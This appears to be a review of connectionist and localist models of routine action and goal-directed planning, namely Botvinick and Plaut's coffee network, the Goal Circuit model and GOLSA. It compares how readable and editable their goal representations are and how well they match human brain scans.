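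### Errors that begin before they show

To imitate absent-mindedness and brain damage, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the hidden units after each action, which corrupted only what the network carried over to the next step. With 50 units, noise with a variance of 0.10 moves the hidden pattern by about √(50 × 0.10) ≈ 2.2, while the opposite corners of the space of possible patterns are about 7.1 apart.

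Around this level and below, the network seldom made mistakes within a subtask. Most of its errors came at the transitions between subtasks, where it carried out a familiar subtask in the wrong place. For example, it skipped the sugar or added cream to tea, its most common error when making tea. The odds of adding cream were 0.02 when tea had been more common than coffee in training, 0.07 when the two had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been more common. People's slips show the same bias toward the more familiar routine.

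The network also sometimes added sugar, then cream, then sugar again. The hand-built model never made this error, which is called recurrent perseveration. To find out how it happened, Botvinick and Plaut ran the network without noise and recorded two reference patterns for each step of adding cream, one with sugar already in the cup and one without. They then measured how far the patterns from noisy runs were from each reference. At the last step of adding cream, the pattern was still closer to the "sugar added" reference in runs that stayed correct, but closer to the "no sugar yet" reference in runs that ended in a second helping of sugar.

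On average, the pattern had crossed over several steps before the mistake. The network still opened the carton and poured the cream correctly, but an observer with the reference patterns could have seen that the record of the sugar was gone. This is a success for reading a distributed code, although the curves are averages over ten runs, and it is unclear how reliably the pattern would predict a mistake in a single run.

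The two reference patterns move closer together toward the middle of adding cream and apart again near the end, which led to the prediction that the same amount of noise would do more harm in the middle. When Botvinick and Plaut added a burst of noise at a single step, it caused many errors if it came mid-subtask and none if it came at the end. The errors appeared only at the next join. Botvinick and Bylsma then interrupted people making coffee and found that they also made more errors after an interruption in the middle of a subtask.

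More noise disrupted the subtasks themselves. The share of actions outside any completed subtask rose from 1% at a variance of 0.10 to 11% at 0.30 and 58% at 0.50. A single kind of damage produced errors ranging from slips to severe disorganization, and omissions increased faster than other errors, as they do in more impaired patients. But at a variance of 0.20, omissions made up 77% of the network's errors, compared with typically 30 to 40% in studies of patients, and only the most impaired patients make mostly omissions.

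These omissions are partly due to the single-step examples. Picking up, putting down and looking at things are plausible in far more situations than opening a carton is. When noise makes the hidden pattern resemble no particular situation, the network tends to choose an action that was correct in many contexts. It then handles objects without completing the subtask.

### The code or the training data

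Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, criticized both the network and the theory behind it, using arguments and additional simulations. A weakness of the network is evidence against distributed codes only if the code, not the training data, causes it.

The training sequences suggest why the network sometimes skips the cream or the sugar. After adding sugar, the network receives the same input in a coffee run as in a tea run: brown liquid and a spoon in hand. If noise shifts the hidden pattern from coffee to tea, the network puts down the spoon and drinks without adding cream. If the cream went in first, the network has to distinguish "cream added, sugar still to come" from "both added", and it skips the sugar if it mistakes the first state for the second. The distributed code contributes to the problem because it represents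 these differences as small shifts of a shared pattern. But the size of the shifts depends on training, and training without noise does little to make them larger than an undisturbed run requires. Training with noise would probably have pushed the patterns further apart, so the omissions are weak evidence against distributed codes in general.

A harder test is whether a network can use a familiar subtask in an unfamiliar task. Botvinick and Plaut expected such networks to do well on it. They wrote that someone entering a Wendy's for the first time knows roughly what to do from other fast-food restaurants, and that this sort of generalization follows naturally from distributed representations. They also mentioned an unpublished observation from 2002 that networks of this kind can swap equivalent sequences to produce combinations they weren't trained on.

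This kind of transfer requires more than similar patterns. To add sugar to an unfamiliar drink, the network has to enter the familiar series of patterns, preserve the information about the new drink through all 11 steps and then continue with that drink instead of coffee or tea. It was trained to do this with only two drinks. A network trained on the same subtasks in dozens of tasks might well learn to keep information about the task and the subtask apart, so if this one failed, its narrow training set would be much of the reason. The code would also contribute, because the drink and the subtask share the same units and nothing in the design guarantees that a subtask will run the same way in a new setting. In the hand-built model, the "dip spoon" node works the same way whichever schema excites it, so the model can recombine subtasks without any training.

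### Learning tea and losing coffee

A network that has learned to make coffee can forget how if it is then trained only on making tea. Psychologists call this catastrophic interference. The two tasks use the same hidden units and largely the same weights, so every weight change that improves tea-making also affects coffee-making. This damage accumulates unless coffee sequences keep appearing in training, which lets backpropagation repair it.

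Botvinick and Plaut mixed coffee, tea and single-step examples throughout training because, they said, models with distributed representations need this. They justified the mixing with a theory of fast and slow learning systems, in which the hippocampus replays new experience to the cortex. Plaut and McClelland had used the same theory against Page. Botvinick and Plaut admitted that their account depends on this theory, which was still in dispute.

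Of the network's weaknesses, this one is most clearly due to the distributed code. The order of the training examples determines whether the loss occurs, but a network with a separate hidden unit for every step of every task could learn tea without changing the weights from the coffee units. It would need a very large number of units, however, and would generalize little from one drink to the other.

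Interference also affects interpretability, though neither side discussed it in these terms. To teach the network to make cocoa, an engineer would have to put all the old sequences back into the training set, and the new training would shift the hidden patterns for coffee and tea even if the behavior stayed the same. The engineer would then have to re-record the reference patterns that revealed the missing sugar. In the hand-built model, adding a schema changes the competition among the old ones but leaves their labels in place.

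### Goals as causes or as descriptions

Botvinick and Plaut disagreed most with Cooper and Shallice about what a goal is. For Botvinick and Plaut, a schema or goal can be a useful description of what the network does over time, but "the system itself contains no schemas at all". The network starts making coffee because earlier events have left it in a state that leads to coffee-making. Cooper and Shallice replied that a theory cannot explain how flexible people are unless its goals and schemas are explicit, arranged in a hierarchy and able to cause behavior.

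Botvinick and Plaut had two reasons for doubting explicit goals in routine behavior. First, goals depend on context. Cleaning the house means one thing on an ordinary day and another before a visit from one's mother, and most models with goal nodes don't account for this. Second, some activities, such as taking a walk or playing the violin, have no obvious goal, yet people do them in an orderly way.

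They also pointed to behavior that looks goal-directed, since the network uses the sugar bowl and the packet interchangeably and keeps sipping until the cup is empty. Neither example proves much. They had trained the network directly on both ways of adding sugar, in both drinks. In the coffee and tea sequences, the cup is always empty after exactly two sips, so a network that had learned to sip twice would behave the same as one that had learned to sip until the cup was empty. Testing the network with a larger cup would have distinguished these two possibilities.

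The experiment with blended patterns complicates the claim that goals only describe the network's behavior. Moving the hidden pattern from tea toward coffee changed what the network did next, so something in the network that differs between the two tasks does cause its actions. In that sense Cooper and Shallice were right to insist on causes, but this cause works more like a memory of which routine is under way than like a goal. It doesn't specify a result, such as a sweet drink, that the network could compare with the current situation or reach by a method it had never practiced. People do both, and Botvinick and Plaut accepted that human action sometimes involves explicit goals, but they objected to making such goals the basis of all routine behavior.

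Besides complaining about the focus on implementation details, Botvinick and Plaut argued in their 2006 reply that their critics had underestimated the power of recurrent networks as a class and partly misdescribed how the two accounts are related. The point about power has some merit, since the failures of one 50-unit network trained on two drinks are weak evidence about what a larger one could learn from richer experience. It does less to support the 2004 model as an explanation of human behavior, because showing that some recurrent network could recombine subtasks doesn't explain how people do it. Interference is also more than an implementation detail, since Botvinick and Plaut had themselves attributed it to distributed representations in general. Cooper and Shallice (2006) ended the exchange with a three-page rejoinder, *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be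 so easily dismissed*, in which they maintained their position.

### What the hidden-layer analyses make up for

Analyses of the hidden layer provide much of the information that labels would have given. Distances to reference patterns showed which drink the network was making and whether it had added the sugar, and they revealed errors before the behavior did. However, Botvinick and Plaut knew which contexts to compare because they had written the tasks. They looked for a trace of the sugar because they knew that the sugar was invisible and that the next action depended on it. Someone given the trained network without the list of sequences would have to guess what it might be tracking, and the plots would show only the comparisons that person had thought to make.

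The analyses are much less useful for tracing influences. In the hand-built model, an observer can list every influence on a schema. The recurrent network has 2,500 feedback weights, and Botvinick and Plaut did not trace any of them. They attribute an error to the network's hidden pattern having come to resemble one that goes with the wrong action. This account explains the errors well and predicted a new finding about people, but it does not explain how the weights preserve the record of the sugar through 11 steps of handling a carton.

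Editing the goal is even harder when the network was never trained on the new one. An operator can switch the network from tea to coffee because patterns for both exist. For tea with cream, which it made only by mistake, there is no correct run to record a pattern from, and no labeled unit represents the task after the first step. Botvinick and Plaut suggested that, for tasks that need explicit goals, the hidden layer could be connected to a new group of units that represent desired states of the agent or its surroundings.

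## A learning network with goal units added

*The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) starts from Botvinick and Plaut's recurrent network, keeps its distributed hidden layer and connects that layer to a set of labeled goal units. The network was never trained to make tea with cream, but when an operator turns on the "add cream" unit while it is making tea, it succeeds in 70 to 80% of attempts.

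In *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009) presented a recurrent network meant to learn, as Botvinick and Plaut's does, and also to let a supervisory system steer it at any point, as in Cooper and Shallice's hand-built model.

Cooper and colleagues compare the supervisory system to a rider and the routine system to a horse. In this analogy, the goal units are the reins. The rider chooses which way to turn at a crossroads but wouldn't know which leg the horse should move next, and on a familiar road the horse gets home without help.

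### Eighteen labeled goals

The network has almost the same layout as Botvinick and Plaut's, but adds 18 goal units to the input and 18 matching output units that predict the goals for the next step. Two of the goals are making tea and making coffee, five are subtasks such as adding sugar, and 11 are short routines such as getting the spoon, opening a container or stirring.

Several goal units can be on at once. When the network is stirring sugar into coffee under full guidance, the units for "make coffee", "add sugar" and "stir" are all active. The goals therefore have a factored localist code, while the record of what has happened so far is still distributed across the hidden layer.

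Botvinick and Plaut had suggested units for desired states of the world, but this network's goal units are closer to names for things to do. Nothing in the network compares the goal "add sugar" with what is in the cup. During training, a separate program keeps track of the tray and works out which action would bring the current goal closer.

### Three routes through one hidden layer

If g(t) stands for the activations of the goal units at step t, the hidden layer follows the earlier network's rule with one term added:

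h(t) = f(W·x(t) + R·h(t−1) + G·g(t)).

Each term is a route to action. The direct route, W·x(t), uses the objects in view and in hand. It rules out impossible actions, such as tearing open the sugar bowl, and favors actions that were common in similar situations, but it usually leaves several candidates. The context route, R·h(t−1), narrows these down using earlier inputs and actions. The goal circuit, G·g(t), matters most where one subtask ends and another begins, because the objects alone are a poor guide to the next action. The predicted goals return as input on the next step, possibly after the supervisory system has changed them.

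Backpropagation trains all three routes together. In each round of training, the network attempts each of the 18 goals once, so it practices adding sugar both as a separate task and while making coffee. The program builds the correct sequence one action at a time. The same goal can lead to different sequences, because a search for sugar sometimes turns up the packet and sometimes the bowl.

The three terms are added, so an observer can calculate exactly how much of a hidden unit's input came from the goal units. How much of its activation came from them is harder to determine, because f flattens out at both ends. Suppose the first two terms sum to 0. A contribution of 2 from the goal units then raises the activation from 0.50 to 0.88. If practice has strengthened the other routes so that they sum to 4, the same contribution raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998. A goal unit could therefore lose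 influence even if none of its own weights changed. Cooper and colleagues did not measure whether this happens. They use hypothetical activations, rather than values from a trained network, to illustrate how the routes combine.

The Goal Circuit paper contrasts its model with one that Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005, in which a controller chooses between a habit system and a planning system according to which is likely to be more accurate. An observer of that earlier model could see which system was controlling behaviour. In the Goal Circuit model, habit and goal act on the same hidden units, which lets a supervisor intervene at any level of the task but makes it harder to attribute an action to either one.

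### Learning to manage without the goals

People need less deliberate control as a task becomes familiar. Ordinary training, with the correct goal units always on, would instead make the network depend on those units more and more, because backpropagation would strengthen their connections. In half of the training rounds, Cooper and colleagues therefore switched off all the goal inputs after the first step. In the other half, they supplied the correct goals and subgoals throughout. The network had to learn to keep its own record of the task, but training also encouraged it to use the goal units when they were on.

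In the first simulation, they trained 50 networks to each of four levels of practice and tested every network 100 times on each goal. Each attempt began with random activations in the hidden layer. It counted as correct if the network achieved the goal and then chose the action "say done". The table shows the results for making a whole drink.

| Training rounds | Goal units off after first step | Correct goals supplied at every step |
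|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | Over 95% |
| 10,000 | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| 40,000 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

After 100,000 rounds, the networks without goal input were correct 99% of the time. For subtasks and short routines, they were already close to perfect after 10,000. The networks therefore stopped depending on the goal units first for the shorter tasks and later for whole drinks. The share of training with the goals switched off stayed constant, so this change came from better learning in the hidden layer and not from gradually removing the goal input.

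People show a similar pattern. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2010), in *Action selection in complex routinized sequential behaviors*, found that people doing computer-based tasks were slower to choose an action at the transitions between subtasks. A demanding second task increased this slowing, but Cooper and colleagues report that the increase was smaller with practice. This fits the idea that deliberate control matters most at the transitions and becomes less necessary with practice, but it doesn't show that the brain learns this by practicing half the time without a goal.

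The test with goals off after the first step is also the closest to Botvinick and Plaut's, and it shows that the new network can do most of what theirs did. Even with the correct goals supplied, the new network sometimes left the sugar or the cream out of coffee, because it had learned to add them in either order and occasionally confused the two orders. Botvinick and Plaut's network made such omissions when they added noise. *The Goal Circuit Model* describes its network as robust to noise in the introduction, and the caption of one graph mentions noise in the hidden units with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.20. But the text doesn't describe a test with noise or discuss its results, so it is hard to compare the networks further or to tell whether an active goal unit would have prevented slips such as the second helping of sugar.

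Cooper and colleagues also fed the network's own predicted goals back to it as input. This eventually worked less well for whole drinks than using no goals. After 100,000 rounds, the network got 92% correct with its predicted goals and 99% without goals. The trouble came at choice points such as the one after the coffee grounds, where either sugar or cream can come next. The network learned to predict both goals there at a strength of 0.5, and then received both half-active goals as input.

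Those two half-active units show an observer that the next subtask is still open, which would be hard to see in the hidden layer. They don't show which subtask the network will start, because the predictions reflect how often each subtask came next in training. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a supervisory system could use such conflict as a signal to step in and choose.

### Asking for a drink the network has never made

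The second simulation tested whether a supervisor could override what the network had learned. Cooper and colleagues tested trained networks on tea, coffee and six variants that were not in the training, setting the goal units at every step as a supervisory system would. For tea without sugar, they turned on "drink" as soon as the network had dipped the teabag, although in training "add sugar" had always come next.

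The network made coffee without sugar and coffee without cream almost perfectly. It made tea without sugar and tea with cream correctly only 70 to 80% of the time, and further training did not help. The tea variants were harder because tea had always followed the same order in training, whereas coffee had sugar first in some sequences and cream first in others. The network made ordinary tea more reliably than ordinary coffee, but it was harder to divert from the tea routine.

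The network did worst on drinks with two sugars. Coffee succeeded only about 25% of the time, and tea did better but did not reliably exceed 40%. Habit was again part of the problem, because in tea the first sugar had always led straight to drinking. The other cause was unrelated to goals. The network had been trained only with a closed sugar bowl, and its sugar routine takes off the lid without putting it back, so if it used the bowl twice, it tried to remove a lid that was no longer there.

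The third simulation dealt with this by varying the starting conditions. The network could begin with any one of seven objects or nothing in view, any one of seven or nothing in hand, and each of four containers open or closed. There were 8 × 8 × 2⁴ = 1,024 possible starts, so in 40,000 rounds the network would meet each one only about 40 times for any given goal. It learned more slowly but did very well on most of the drinks by the end, and its success with two-sugar coffee rose to about 75%. When Cooper and colleagues also had the supervisor put the cream between the two sugars, an order that fits the learned transitions, success rose above 95%.

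The "add sugar" unit had the same label in both simulations, but in the second it triggered a routine that worked only with a closed bowl. Someone reading the unit would have known what the network was supposed to do but not when it would fail. The dependence on a closed bowl was in the distributed part of the network, and the experimenters found it by examining the network's failures.

Even so, this network is easier to edit than the earlier one. Botvinick and Plaut had to train a network from scratch to make coffee with one or two scoops. Here an operator can get a second helping from an already trained network by turning on "add sugar" again. But no part of the network represents the number two. The supervisor has to count the helpings, detect when one subtask has finished and turn on the next goal. In these simulations, the experimenters' program did all of that.

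### When the habit runs without its goal

After long practice, a network whose goal inputs are switched off after the first step makes the right drink 99% of the time. The first instruction directs it to make coffee instead of tea, and by the middle of the run the hidden layer carries that information. To read it, an observer would need reference patterns of the kind Botvinick and Plaut recorded. The goal inputs are all at zero by then, so an observer who looked only at them might conclude that the network had no goal.

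If the supervisor leaves the goal units on, they give the correct reading but hardly affect the result. Cooper and colleagues quote the psychologists Wendy Wood and David Neal, who wrote that when a habit and a goal call for the same response, goals are in effect "rendered epiphenomena", meaning side effects with no influence of their own.

The network still usually followed its goals when they were changed instead of removed. When a supervisor turned on "drink" at a point where the habit was to add sugar, the network made tea without sugar in most attempts. With more practice, it relied much less on its goal units, and the advantage of having correct goals for a whole drink fell from more than 45 percentage points to about 5. But it did not become noticeably harder to redirect, as success with the unfamiliar teas stayed roughly the same. This is probably because the goal units were on in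 half of the training rounds right to the end. A network that practiced only without them might stop responding to them, but Cooper and colleagues did not test one.

A goal unit can also mislead an observer when a habit overrides the goal. If the supervisor turns on "drink" and the network reaches for the sugar anyway, the input unit shows the goal the supervisor set, not what the network is doing. The predicted goals at the output depend on the hidden layer, so they might warn the observer of the conflict by showing "add sugar" while the input shows "drink". Cooper and colleagues don't report the predicted goals from failed attempts, so it is unclear how often such a warning would have come in time.

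Foinikianaki, Ikink and colleagues (2025), in *ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior*, tested the effect of removing a goal in a smaller network with 15 hidden units. It had four goal units, one for each of four sequences: coffee or tea, with water as the first or second ingredient. They trained the network until it made no mistakes, froze its weights and held the goal unit for the current sequence at either 1 or 0. The network got every action right with the unit at 1 and about 80% right with it at 0.

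So the goal unit in this network still had an important causal role after training. Foinikianaki and colleagues describe no training with the goals switched off, which would have pushed the hidden layer to work without them. The unit also supplied the order of the ingredients, which was not available elsewhere, since the cue at the start of a run specifies only the drink. A network that had to guess the order would be wrong half the time, and each wrong guess could spoil two of the six steps, so guessing could make about 17% of all actions wrong. That alone could account for most of the errors.

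Setting the goal unit to 1 also moved the hidden patterns for the two versions of a drink further apart. Reference patterns recorded while a goal unit is on may therefore be a poor guide for interpreting the same network's hidden layer when the unit is off.

Both networks have goal units only for tasks they were trained on. In the Goal Circuit model, an operator can put the 18 goals in a new order but cannot request a result that has no unit, such as an empty sugar bowl. To produce such a result, the supervisory system would have to determine which trained routines lead to it and in what order. Cooper and colleagues did not model that part of the system.

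## A planner with one unit for each situation, goal and transition

The Goal Circuit model can pursue only the 18 goals it has units for. The GOLSA model (Goal-Oriented Learning and Selection of Action) has a goal unit for every situation the agent can be in, so an operator can set any situation the model has learned to reach as its goal. *Computational neural mechanisms of goal-directed planning and problem solving* (Fine, Zarr and Brown, 2020) describes the model. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* (Zarr and Brown, 2023) compares its activity with brain scans of people doing the same task.

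GOLSA borrows from control theory, the engineering of systems that act to reduce the difference between an actual state and a desired state. A thermostat does this for temperature, where the right action is obvious, but GOLSA has to find a sequence of actions. It uses a one-hot state code, with one unit for each complete situation, and repeats that code in several layers. If D is a place, one layer has a unit for "the agent is at D" and another has a unit for "D is the goal".

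### Finding the next step

Suppose five places lie on a loop. One path from A to D goes through B and C, and the other goes through E. The agent can walk every link in both directions. It is at A, and its goal is D. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the value of a place halve with each step away from the goal.

| Layer | One unit for each | Activations with the agent at A and the goal at D |
|---|---|---|
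| Current state | Place | A |
| Goal | Place | D |
| Goal gradient | Place | D 1; C and E 0.5; A and B 0.25 |
| Adjacent states | Place | B and E |
| Desired next state | Place | E 0.5; B 0.25 |
| Desired transition | Ordered pair of places | A→E |
| Action output | Action | The move that leads from A to E |

The goal unit for D excites the unit for D in the goal gradient layer. Activation then spreads backward along the transitions stored in the model, from each place to the places that lead to it, so it is highest at the goal and falls with distance. Meanwhile, the current-state unit for A turns on B and E in the adjacent-states layer, because the agent can reach them in one move. The model multiplies these two layers unit by unit, which eliminates every place more than one move away. That leaves 0.25 for B and 0.5 for E, so the model picks E.

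The model turns this choice into an action through its desired-transition layer, which has 5 × 5 = 25 units, one for each ordered pair of places. The current state A and the desired next state E together turn on the unit for A→E, which excites the action the model has learned for that transition. Once the agent reaches E, the model clears its layers and repeats the process, this time picking D.

Now suppose an operator moves the goal to B while the agent is still at A. The gradient becomes 1 at B, 0.5 at A and C, and 0.25 at D and E. Of the two places within reach, B now scores 1 and E scores 0.25, so the model goes to B at once, without any change to its weights.

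Zarr and Brown contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how valuable each action is in each situation. In the simplest methods, those values hold for one goal, so the system has to relearn them when the goal changes. The contrast doesn't hold for reinforcement learning systems that receive the goal as an input and train on many goals, and Zarr and Brown mention one network that can navigate to arbitrary destinations. GOLSA's more distinctive advantage is that it needs no practice at reaching a goal, as long as it knows the transitions along the way.

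### The activation equation

The halving rule stands in for a more complicated process. Most units in GOLSA follow this equation:

da = (1/τ) × [−λa·dt + (1 − a)E·dt − I·dt + εN·√dt]

Here a is the unit's activation and da is the change in it over a short time dt.

- −λa is decay. A unit without input loses activation at a rate proportional to what it has left, so decay alone never takes it below 0.
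- (1 − a)E is excitation, where E is the weighted sum of the activations of the units that excite this one. The factor (1 − a) shrinks as the unit becomes more active, which keeps it from rising above 1.
- −I is inhibition, a similar sum over the connections with negative weights.
- εN√dt is random noise. N comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ε sets its strength. The square root keeps the noise comparable when the simulation uses a different time step.

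The time constant τ determines how quickly all this happens. For example, it is 0.5 in the current-state layer and 1 in the goal gradient.

A few layers multiply inhibition by a as well, so it weakens as the unit becomes less active. Zarr and Brown avoid this in most of the model because such inhibition never fully silences a unit. The model has to silence units completely to leave one winner in a competition and to clear its layers after a move.

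Without noise or inhibition, a unit settles where decay balances excitation, at a = E/(λ + E). In the goal gradient, λ is 1. If every link in the five-place loop has a weight of 1 and the unit for place D stays at 1, the units for places C and E settle at about 0.61 and those for A and B at about 0.53. The model still picks place E over place B, but by a smaller margin than under the halving rule.

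The equation can also rank places differently from the halving rule, because E sums the activation from every route. Suppose one place leads directly to the goal, while another leads to three places that each lead directly to it. With one-way links and weights of 1, the first place settles at 0.50 and the second at 0.60, although the second is a step farther from the goal. Weights below 0.5 would put them in the right order in this case. So an observer who uses the gradient to judge distance also needs to know the weights.

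In *The formation and use of hierarchical cognitive maps in the brain*, Jordan, Navarro and Stringer point out that most earlier planning networks also spread a decaying signal from the goal, and that the decay limits what they can do. If the signal halves at each step, the value of a place ten steps from the goal is less than 0.001. A little noise in the gradient could then hide which of two neighboring places is closer to the goal.

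### Learning the map from random moves

GOLSA starts without knowing any transitions. It makes random moves and learns what each of them does.

Suppose the agent moves from A to E. The current-state layer switches to E, but two other layers still hold A. One has a time constant of 4, so it changes eight times more slowly than the current-state layer, and the other has a decay rate of only 0.001. The model can therefore represent A and E together and turn on a unit for the observed transition A→E. Another layer holds the action the agent just took. By strengthening the right connections, the model learns that E is one move from A and that this action produces the transition. Some connections also keep a brief trace of which units were recently active, which helps link events that happen at different times.

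Zarr and Brown write that the model uses "only localist learning laws", by which they mean local learning rules, not its localist code.

The model uses the same layers for learning and planning. If the gradient layer represented the present place and the goal at the same time, the model might learn a transition that doesn't exist. An oscillating control signal prevents this by alternating between a learning phase, in which the gradient layer receives input from the current state, and an acting phase, in which it receives input from the goal. *Computational neural mechanisms* describes oscillations as essential to both learning and performance. In the program, however, the oscillation and the signal that clears the layers after a move are mathematical functions written into the code, not activity produced by model neurons.

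This way of learning is quick to use but generalizes poorly, as any one-hot code does. The model can't apply what it learns about moving right from A to moving right from C. It also can't plan a route through a link it has never tried.

### Storing several steps

The core model acts as soon as it has chosen the next step. Zarr and Brown added a queue and a layer for a simulated state so that the model could plan further ahead.

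In the example, the model first puts the transition A→E in the queue. It then turns on E in the simulated-state layer, as if the agent had already arrived there. In response, the adjacent-states layer turns on A and D. D has the higher value, so the model adds E→D to the queue, which completes the plan before the agent has moved.

The queue has one unit for each possible transition and stores the order of the steps as differences in activation. When the model starts to act, it carries out the most active transition first, then the next most active, and so on. This method, called competitive queueing, makes a plan easy to read. But each transition has only one activation, so the queue cannot directly store a plan that uses the same transition twice. The shortest path to a single goal never repeats a transition, but an errand might, if the agent had to walk from A to E, return to A for something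 and walk to E again.

### Reading, editing and tracing a plan

GOLSA passes the reading test more fully than the earlier models. Its active units show where the agent is, what its goal is, which place it will try to reach next and which alternative came second. When the model uses the queue, an observer can read the whole plan as a list of labeled transitions. Otherwise only the next step is active, but the observer can work out the rest by following the gradient upward along the learned links.

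Part of this readability comes from the environment program, which supplies the model with its exact current situation. Botvinick and Plaut's coffee network had to store whether it had added sugar, because the sugar was invisible in the cup. If GOLSA made the coffee, something outside the core model would have to keep that record and turn on the right current-state unit. The record that was hard to read in the recurrent network might then move to another program without becoming any clearer.

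The editing test is just as easy for a goal that is a single situation. An operator turns off D and turns on B, and the model replans without further training. Editing the map takes more work, because closing the path between A and E means removing it from both the connections that spread value backward and those that mark adjacent places. The labels identify all of these connections.

Many goals are features of a situation, though, and GOLSA has no units for features. The operator also can't specify how the agent should reach the goal. If the operator wants the agent to get to D without passing through E, turning on D is not enough, because the model will take the shorter path.

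A choice is easy to trace in a small model. B and E were both adjacent to A, and the planner chose E because it was closer to D and so had a higher value. In a large map with many routes, the observer would also have to work out how the routes' contributions add up.

GOLSA can change goals immediately, without retraining, because it stores its knowledge of transitions separately from the goal and recalculates the gradient whenever the goal changes. A network with distributed patterns for places could be designed the same way, so this ability doesn't depend on the localist code. However, the operator of a distributed network would need to know the pattern for B, rather than just turning on a labeled unit.

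### The Tower of Hanoi and the Treasure Hunt

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. Zarr and Brown (2019) report in *The orbitofrontal cortex as a negative feedback control system* that GOLSA learned to solve the puzzle from arbitrary starting positions to arbitrary final ones, with no built-in information about the task.

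For GOLSA, the puzzle is the same kind of problem as walking between places. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* maps the three-disk version onto a path-planning problem with 27 states, one for each legal arrangement of the disks. With this mapping, GOLSA would need 27 units in each state layer and 27 × 27 = 729 in each transition layer. The rules allow 78 of those 729 transitions, counting each direction separately.

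This shows how widely the method applies, but the model has no units for disks or pegs. A person who sees that the smallest disk can always move knows something about all 27 arrangements, while GOLSA has to learn the consequences of moving it separately in each one. If an operator wanted the smallest disk on the right-hand peg and didn't care about the others, nine different goal units would fit the request.

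The Treasure Hunt, the task that Zarr and Brown used for their brain scans, has four places: a field with a scarecrow, a farmhouse lawn, a tree stump with an axe and a pasture with cows. The places form a square, and the player can move along its sides but not diagonally. At the start of each round, the player learns where the key and the treasure chest are, and must get the key before opening the chest. Both locations change from round to round, so a system that had learned to value one place would soon be wrong.

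Zarr and Brown trained the model thoroughly on the four places, then turned its learning off and supplied the goals from outside. When the key and the chest were in different places, they first set the goal to the key's location, then switched it to the chest's once the model had queued that step. The model found each move by itself, but it could not have worked out that the key had to come first, because its state units represented places and not whether the agent had the key.

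One reviewer of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* raised a similar objection to that paper's network, arguing that its reward inputs, which specified future times and locations, might already contain most of the plan. GOLSA is less open to this objection on a single trip, because one active goal unit does not specify the route. The objection partly applies to the two-part rounds, because the experimenters provided the order of the goals, which is the most important part of the plan.

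### Comparing the model with brain scans

Zarr and Brown had 24 people play the Treasure Hunt in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow related to brain activity. All had scored at least 90% in a practice version, and in the scanner they made errors on 2.4% of responses. The buttons assigned to the four directions changed at random on each trial, and players saw the assignment only after they had planned their move. This separated the plan from the finger movement that carried it out.

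The researchers wanted to know whether any brain regions represented the task the way particular GOLSA layers do. The four units of a model layer can't be matched one by one to the millions of neurons in a brain region, so the researchers used representational similarity analysis, which compares the relations between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves.

1. They defined 96 conditions from 4 starting places, 8 types of trial and 3 moments within a trial (reading the problem, responding and seeing the result).
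2. For a given model layer, they correlated its pattern of activation in each condition with its pattern in every other condition. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gave a table of how different the conditions were.
3. They made the same kind of table for each small sphere of brain tissue, 10 mm in radius, using the pattern of activity across the 93 voxels in it. A voxel is one of the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain.
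4. They correlated the two tables. A positive result meant that the conditions that looked alike in the layer also tended to look alike in that part of the brain.

The goal and goal-gradient layers matched activity in the visual cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that earlier research had linked to value and to maps of a task. The desired-transition layer matched activity in the hippocampus and striatum, and the queue matched activity in parts of the temporal lobe and the front of the brain. As a control, Zarr and Brown ran the analysis on a layer of random noise and found no match.

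The matches were statistically significant but small. The peak correlations ranged from 0.0045 to 0.0885, and even the largest means that the two tables share less than 1% of their variance. Low correlations are expected because brain scans are noisy, but with values this low, many other explanations remain possible. The noise control suggests that the analysis does not produce matches from random data, but noise contains no information about the task. A better test would compare GOLSA with other models that can do the task, which Zarr and Brown leave for future work.

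Even a much stronger correlation would not show that the brain has one neuron for each place. Here are two codes for the four places in the Treasure Hunt.

| Place | One unit per place | One unit per pair of places |
|---|---|---|
| Scarecrow | 1000 | 111000 |
| Farmhouse | 0100 | 100110 |
| Stump | 0010 | 010101 |
| Pasture | 0001 | 001011 |

The code in the middle column is one-hot. In the code on the right, each unit is on for two places and each place turns on three units, so the code is distributed and no single unit identifies a place. Yet the correlation between any two different places is exactly −1/3 in both codes, so their tables of differences are identical and representational similarity analysis could not distinguish them. The scans make the codes even harder to distinguish, because each voxel combines the activity of a very large number of neurons.

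*Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity* (Cheng and Brown, 2024) compared the same scans with a trained network that plans by proposing subgoals. Its goal representation and its subgoal network matched areas in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the region where GOLSA's layers had matched. Other parts matched the putamen, which is in the striatum. So scans from the same task resemble both a model with a unit for each place and one that learns its internal patterns. A match between representations doesn't imply that the brain and the model use the same kind of code, and Zarr and Brown acknowledge that it doesn't imply that they perform the same computations either.

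### Choosing a goal instead of training one

Zarr and Brown think that explicit goals make behavior more robust than rules or schemas, whether or not the brain works this way. A rule links a stimulus to a response, so producing the response satisfies the rule, whatever happens next. A goal specifies a result, so if an action fails and leaves GOLSA in an unexpected situation, the model plans again from there. In their example of an extended version of the model, the goal of having coffee would activate a lower-level goal of having hot water.

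This would address a weakness of Cooper and Shallice's model, which can mark the milk as added when it has used the sugar packet instead. GOLSA needs no such checklist because it compares the present situation with the goal. But it can recover from an error only if its current-state unit is correct and it has learned a way out of the current situation. Coffee with oatmeal in it may have no unit, and even if it does, the model may never have tried any actions from that situation.

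Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have argued more broadly for explicitly chosen goals. The usual way to give a learning system a goal is to reward it for good behavior, but many goals can fit the same rewards. If an agent on the five-place loop always starts at A and gets a reward at D, it might learn to seek D, or merely to keep walking in one direction until something happens. These two goals would lead to different behavior only when the agent started somewhere else.

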